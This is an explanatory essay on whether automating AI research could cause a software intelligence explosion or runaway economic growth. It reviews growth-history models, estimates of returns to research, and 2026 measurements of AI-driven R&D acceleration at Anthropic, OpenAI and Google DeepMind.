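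Roodman also replied, pointing out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which is a stricter condition than a runaway requires. Roodman estimates that the growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, since his model fits the 19th century poorly. Fitted only to data up to 1700, the model gives about a 5% chance of output as high as in 1820, and output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913.

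More recent productivity data also appear to show jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) found that total factor productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. That amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these jumps, the percentage growth rate falls.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for the chance of another acceleration. Hanson, who believes growth speeds up in jumps, expects a more violent change than Roodman's curve implies over the next decade or two. Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts were "at least comparably plausible" and that people should have their seatbelts buckled whichever is right.

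### The last 150 years

Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, according to Davidson (2021). He reconciles this with the longer historical acceleration in growth by citing the fall in birth rates. His report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

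World output has also grown more slowly than either projection implied. In Hanson's fitted curve, industry catches up with the older mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then. Roodman's figures show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, or less than 4% a year. The four most recent observations, from 1990 onwards, were also all lower than his own model predicted. Roodman suggests that a model with several variables might fit these decades better. Thirty years is a small part of the period these studies cover, but it is the part with the best data.

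### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of runaway growth in American data. He defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his model, firms can replace workers with rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves capital by 10% a year, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

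He first tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that technology is making cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. His other six tests concern production, with data up to about 2015:

1. Capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity above 1. The estimates are close to 1, and Nordhaus could not tell which side they fall on. The result is ambiguous.
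2. Productivity growth is rising. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The result is negative.
3. Capital's share of income is rising. It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000, so the result is positive, but at that pace it would reach 80% only around 2100, give or take 20 years.
4. The capital stock is growing ever faster relative to output. The ratio of capital to output had drifted down since 1960. The result is negative.
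5. Information capital is a growing share of all capital. It was, mainly because of intellectual property such as software, although the share of computers themselves had recently fallen. The result is positive, but on the existing trend the share would take more than a century to reach 80%.
6. Official statistics are hiding an acceleration. If they missed improvements in information technology, the industries that use it would show unexplained jumps in productivity, and there was no broad sign of this. The result is negative.

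Nordhaus's tests, published in final form in 2021, are good evidence against a gradual takeover by information capital that was already well advanced. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because he considers the replacement of labour in production rather than the automation of research. He also gives an example of how complete automation could have a sudden effect. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes pilots as a limit altogether. Statistics from the one-pilot stage would not show how close the next step was. The dates in the third and fifth tests are straight-line projections of a process that is supposed to accelerate, and Nordhaus calls such projections "primitive".

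### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The second test is still close to negative. American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which looks like an acceleration. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% on a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

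The fifth test has probably become more positive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of American GDP, while all other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects that the build-out will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway boom. However, the test concerns the whole stock of capital, which changes much more slowly than annual spending.

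So far this investment has added little to output. Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that was imported equipment, which does not count towards GDP. He estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Even if the spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the build-out alone would raise GDP by only about 0.7% by the end of 2028.

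An earlier calculation by Furman suggested a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's finding that American growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation left those categories out and made no other adjustments. The newer one is a better guide to what the boom has changed because it allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that hold back other investment. The newer estimate may still be too low, since Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses.

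Furman's estimate covers the effect of spending money on AI but leaves out any gain from using it, which is where runaway growth would have to come from. He thinks productivity gains from AI are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### When the next change might come

The rate of growth has changed before. Even Garfinkel is confident that it rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. It probably also changed as farming spread, though the evidence for that is much poorer. We therefore can't assume that growth must always stay near its present rate.

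The growth record is not enough to date the next change. Hanson tried several methods and got different dates. If the industrial mode lasts for as much growth in output as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of comparing the modes give 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. He also tested his preferred model on data up to 1900, and it put the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model's estimates of timing are less reliable than its estimates of growth rates.

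Roodman's date of 2047 looks more precise, but his range assumes that his equation has the right form. Even if it does, chance matters a great deal over long periods. Of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BC and others have not by AD 5000. Garfinkel suggests that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. He sets no deadline, so that figure is consistent with a jump in ten years or in a thousand.

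## Whether automated AI research could accelerate without limit

People did the research behind every acceleration in the growth record, and the supply of people grows slowly. If AI systems could do AI research, better software would supply more research effort without extra people or chips. A software intelligence explosion would follow if each improvement added enough effort to produce the next one faster than the last. Progress would slow if the remaining improvements became harder to find faster than research effort grew.

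### The loop step by step

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work a chip does when running it. With research effort written as E, Jones's equation for research becomes

dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β).

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with kA and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of software:

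(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β), where c = k^λ.

When software doubles in quality, the automated workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 23% with every doubling. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, it falls by 19%. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

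For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32, so a software intelligence explosion requires research on AI software to give much better returns than most research does.

### Estimates of the returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works when software improves at a steady percentage rate while effort grows, because the extra effort must then be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12, r is 1.33.

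They estimated the speed of software progress from data on several fields. In image recognition, OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to run a system of fixed quality fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in each field. Software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so they concluded that full automation of AI research would probably lead to accelerating progress.

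*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range for r as 1 to 4 and compares it with estimates from three other studies.

| Field | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
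| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Three of the four central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Based on these figures, acceleration after full automation is somewhat more likely than not, provided nothing outside the equation prevents it.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The same condition is central to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier conclusion.

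The paper first estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

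They then work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. They assume the first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate from software improvements. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next one takes only 76% as long. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after about 8.5 doublings. They add up nine, which take about 17 months in total.

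That total is correct. Solving the equation for exactly 8.5 doublings gives 17.1 months, by which time software is about 370 times better. At today's pace, the same improvement would take 38 months. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Progress is only twice today's pace after nine and a half months, four times after 14, and ten times after 17.1. The pace becomes infinite at 19 months, so the model must fail less than two months after progress reaches ten times today's pace.

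The date is sensitive to λ. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, but the average used here is 1.40. With r unchanged, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months if λ is 1 and after 44 months if λ is 0.5. However, the example starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. Such a jump would bring the date forward.

The example also requires r to stay at 1.4. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then. With these figures, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. If software could become only ten times better, progress would peak at about 2.5 times today's pace. The peak would be six times today's pace with a hundredfold improvement and about 15 times with a thousandfold improvement.

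### Efficiency and capability

Using a single quantity A implicitly assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

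In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Here η is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency, and μ is the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in his main estimate. The left side of the first condition is the return on efficiency, and that of the second is the return on capability.

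Efficiency alone can't accelerate research without limit, because the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. If AI can do half the tasks, a company with unlimited computing power can still do only about six times as much research as its human staff could alone. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is about 60 times as much.

Greater capability alone can't accelerate research without limit, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Suppose a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it also employs 1,000 people. The company can never do more research than 2,000 people would, however many tasks AI learns to do. With the same chips, only better efficiency increases the automated workforce.

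Tadepalli estimated the return on efficiency by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of staff numbers at leading AI companies. Better software has cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions by a factor of about 3.2 a year. He pooled this figure with three lower estimates based on training and got a factor of about 2.5. Staff numbers have grown by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year. Together, these rates give a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

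Tadepalli measured capability by how long the tasks that AI can complete take a skilled person. On tests by the evaluation organization METR, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, based on how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks. His estimate of the return on capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

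He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. The median return on capability was 2.01, lower than his main estimate, because that estimate uses values of σ and the task-length figure above the middle of their ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
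| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and other reasonable ranges would give a different percentage. A more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

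The estimates behind this vary widely. The lowest of the four that Tadepalli pooled, by Gundlach and colleagues, is efficiency growth of only 9% a year, excluding improvements whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Using that estimate alone would lower the return on efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.1.

His model also leaves out two things that could make an explosion more likely. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it does not cover full automation. And if AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency on that task.

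### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, software improves continuously, but real improvements come in rounds. Researchers design a change, test it, perhaps train a new model, and only then use the better system to develop the next change. The generation time is how long one round takes.

Ord shows that generation time decides whether the loop can reach a mathematical singularity. After any finite number of rounds, the software has improved by only a finite amount. To reach infinity at a finite date, the loop must go through infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, both of which must hold:

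- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because their sum never exceeds two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet. The gains can shrink each time, provided that their sum has no limit. If the first condition fails, there is no singularity, even if each round multiplies the software's quality by more than the last.

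Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and the fourth a quarter. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point the computers' speed becomes infinite.

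Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four are unaffected, and every later one takes three months.

| Time from start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | | 512 |
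| 10 years | | 537 million |

The floor removes the singularity, and growth settles at a factor of 16 a year. That is ordinary exponential growth, but far faster than any in the history of computing. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would be super-exponential despite the floor.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of improvement must take. Some rounds take seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the instructions and tools around it, but these improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains quickly. Designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He expects progress to speed up while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

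He does not conclude that the process would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a company would still make a decade of progress every year.

### Training runs and experiments

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is a serious obstacle to the 17-month example. By the end of that example, software becomes twice as good about every two weeks. If each round of improvement required a three-month training run, each run would have to make the software about a hundred times better to keep up.

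Companies can reduce training time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of retraining it from the start, and by using more efficient algorithms to train a system of a given quality faster. Eth and Davidson think these workarounds could be enough for an explosion, though a slower one. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a training run can't also be used to make the next model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds can help.

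The computing power needed for experiments could be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed by definition. If 5,000 people share a company's chips for experiments today, 20 million automated researchers would each have one four-thousandth as much. They might choose better experiments, but they could not run many more in total.

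How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If they can, researchers can keep testing ideas with little compute. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is not possible. Better algorithms alone do not remove this obstacle, because they make the largest training runs and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experiment chips to measure how well the labour can replace the chips, but the results were inconclusive.

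Past software progress may also have depended on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. Changes that help more at larger scales accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale accounted for the remaining factor of 2.6. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might invent algorithms that need larger computers to show their full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available.

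### The case that the loop is too weak

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the present loop, which still includes people, can sustain itself. They multiply three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much AI capabilities rise with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with greater capabilities. The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1.

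They put the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

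Actual gains appear to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than the company's leading model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If that is accurate, productivity rose 9% per point, and the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. The authors think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

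*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) uses this model to estimate that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a technology writer who is usually optimistic about the pace of progress, argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that progress shows no sign of running away. He adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Research effort has been tripling every year, and a company with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year for a decade would employ almost 300 million people. Human effort cannot keep growing at that rate, so much of the effort that AI adds may only make up for the slowdown.

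This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has already begun. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the benefit of AI may not rise evenly with its capabilities. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made no difference to researchers and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 8 points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Naam also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

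The economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe could also strengthen a software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself, since companies already buy more chips as their revenue grows. Progress would be slower than in a pure software explosion, but it could still accelerate.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that machines quickly becoming far more intelligent than people is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders have not supplied strong enough evidence. In his view, they assume that each improvement will lead to another of similar size, but experience in many fields suggests that ideas get harder to find and that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. He adds that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance.

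Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. The estimates of r are an attempt to meet that burden, but their ranges are too wide to do so. The calculation of r already includes his point about ideas, through β, so that point is not a further reason to doubt an estimate of r above 1. The objection about modest improvements depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Neither scale measures how much research a better system could do, which is what matters for the loop.

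An explosion could also be limited to a narrow range of abilities. AI research may be easier to automate than most work because software can check many of the results automatically. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, and that progress in other abilities could lag far behind. Progress might also come in spurts. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, automated researchers can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on some other part of the system.

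Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but expect much smaller effects on the economy. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Their objection is to economic forecasts and is compatible with an explosion in software.

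### Why the estimates differ

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies estimate different things. Naam and Cunningham and colleagues measure the present loop, while Eth and Davidson estimate how strong it would be after full automation. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate even if people always kept some tasks. All of these studies could be right, since the loop could be too weak today but strong enough in a few years.

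Other differences come from measurement. The number of automated researchers depends on how cheaply a company can run its models, but most estimates of r use the cost of training them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Researchers also measure effort in different ways. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. Tadepalli used company staff numbers, but his staff figures cover a longer period than his main efficiency figures.

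The largest bias may come from computing power, which grew rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover. If some software progress depended on more chips, crediting all of it to researchers overstates r. Most estimates also have biases in the other direction, because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a few extra ordinary ones.

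More precise measurement of r would not completely settle whether growth ends in a singularity. Ord points out that the answer depends on returns at every future level of technology, while data cover only the levels already reached. Returns could be above 1 now and fall later, or rise after a slow start. He therefore recommends also tracking generation times and asking AI companies to report them.

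Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which an AI company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and chips for experiments, and compares their progress. If teams with more automated researchers but no extra chips made little additional progress, the shortage of chips would probably prevent a software intelligence explosion. The experiment would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

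## What measurements inside AI companies show

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from inside AI companies, which can track unreleased models and see how their own researchers use them. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the companies have provided most of what the public knows. An exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which an outside group spent eleven weeks with one company's data.

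### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

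Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail nearly all of its questions and later ones pass nearly all of them. The index gets around this by giving each benchmark a difficulty, D, and each model a capability, C, and choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores together. In outline, the formula is

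expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1, a model 2 points above the difficulty scores 88%, and one 4 points above scores 98%. The first 2 points of capability therefore add 38 percentage points to the score, and the next 2 add only 10. Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the score becomes a large error in capability, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the top.

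On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

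The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old rate. When internal models are included, the faster pace continues after the jump.

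METR's team had evidence beyond the index, but few outsiders can judge it. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The public figures alone support some acceleration at Anthropic but leave its size very uncertain. The more confident figure of two is a judgment that readers have to take on trust.

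Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

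### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI adds about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

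METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That leaves the chips researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, so some of the gain credited to AI belongs to the extra chips. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

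software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain, measured in logarithms. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% gives AI a 44% share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

A software intelligence explosion has to continue on a fixed stock of chips, so only the part of the gain due to labour is relevant to it. It is still reasonable to say that AI caused the whole gain in 2026, since the chips would have been less useful without it.

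Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better software and larger training runs. If software supplies half of that growth and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplies two thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

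Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the growth of compute has not changed, a two- to threefold gain in software requires the square of that gain in labour, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, equivalent to researchers doing ten days' work every day.

Tadepalli's point also weakens this inference. If labour and compute are again weighted equally, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour if research compute stays on its previous trend, but only three times if compute also triples.

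Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. In an earlier and more critical review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey at the company provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own productivity.

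Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why even a fourfold productivity gain is a higher bar than it sounds. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the company had reached a fourfold gain. If Cotra is right, the gain is now well above that.

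### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about whether its models are improving faster. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. At list prices, the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents, and one in ten spent more than $7,000.

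These are measures of input, so an agent that works all night on the wrong idea adds as much running time as one that succeeds. Completed tasks are a better guide. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but the two figures may not cover the same kind of work, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The rise understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them. In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

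Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its model Gemini 4 Argon reportedly shows linear growth in capability. If DeepMind's index is scaled like Epoch's, linear growth means the pace of progress has not changed, which would be evidence against an acceleration shared by all the leading companies. AI might still be contributing, since progress might have slowed without it, as Naam suggests. The result also would not contradict METR, because one company can speed up while another does not.

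### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware.

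Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output, assuming that each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is easy to doubt because code now takes much less effort to produce.

METR also tried to measure the gain directly, in a 2025 trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is little evidence of AI's effect in 2026. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust polls like the one at Anthropic.

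The trial proved hard to repeat. Developers in the follow-up study held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound and that the study was likely missing the most active users of AI. In its February progress report, METR (2026) also explains that timing individual tasks becomes less informative once a developer has several agents working on different tasks at once.

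Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate how much value AI adds. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately, defining value as how much the person's team or managers would care about the result. Someone who uses AI to make twenty charts in the time one used to take is much faster at making charts, but the gain in value is small if nineteen of them were not worth making before.

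Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out in September 2026 a chain that leads from delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion. The measurements in this section fit a chain of five links:

1. Agents complete tasks that researchers hand to them.
2. Researchers get more done overall.
3. Software improves faster.
4. Models become more capable at a faster rate.
5. Each improvement brings the next one sooner.

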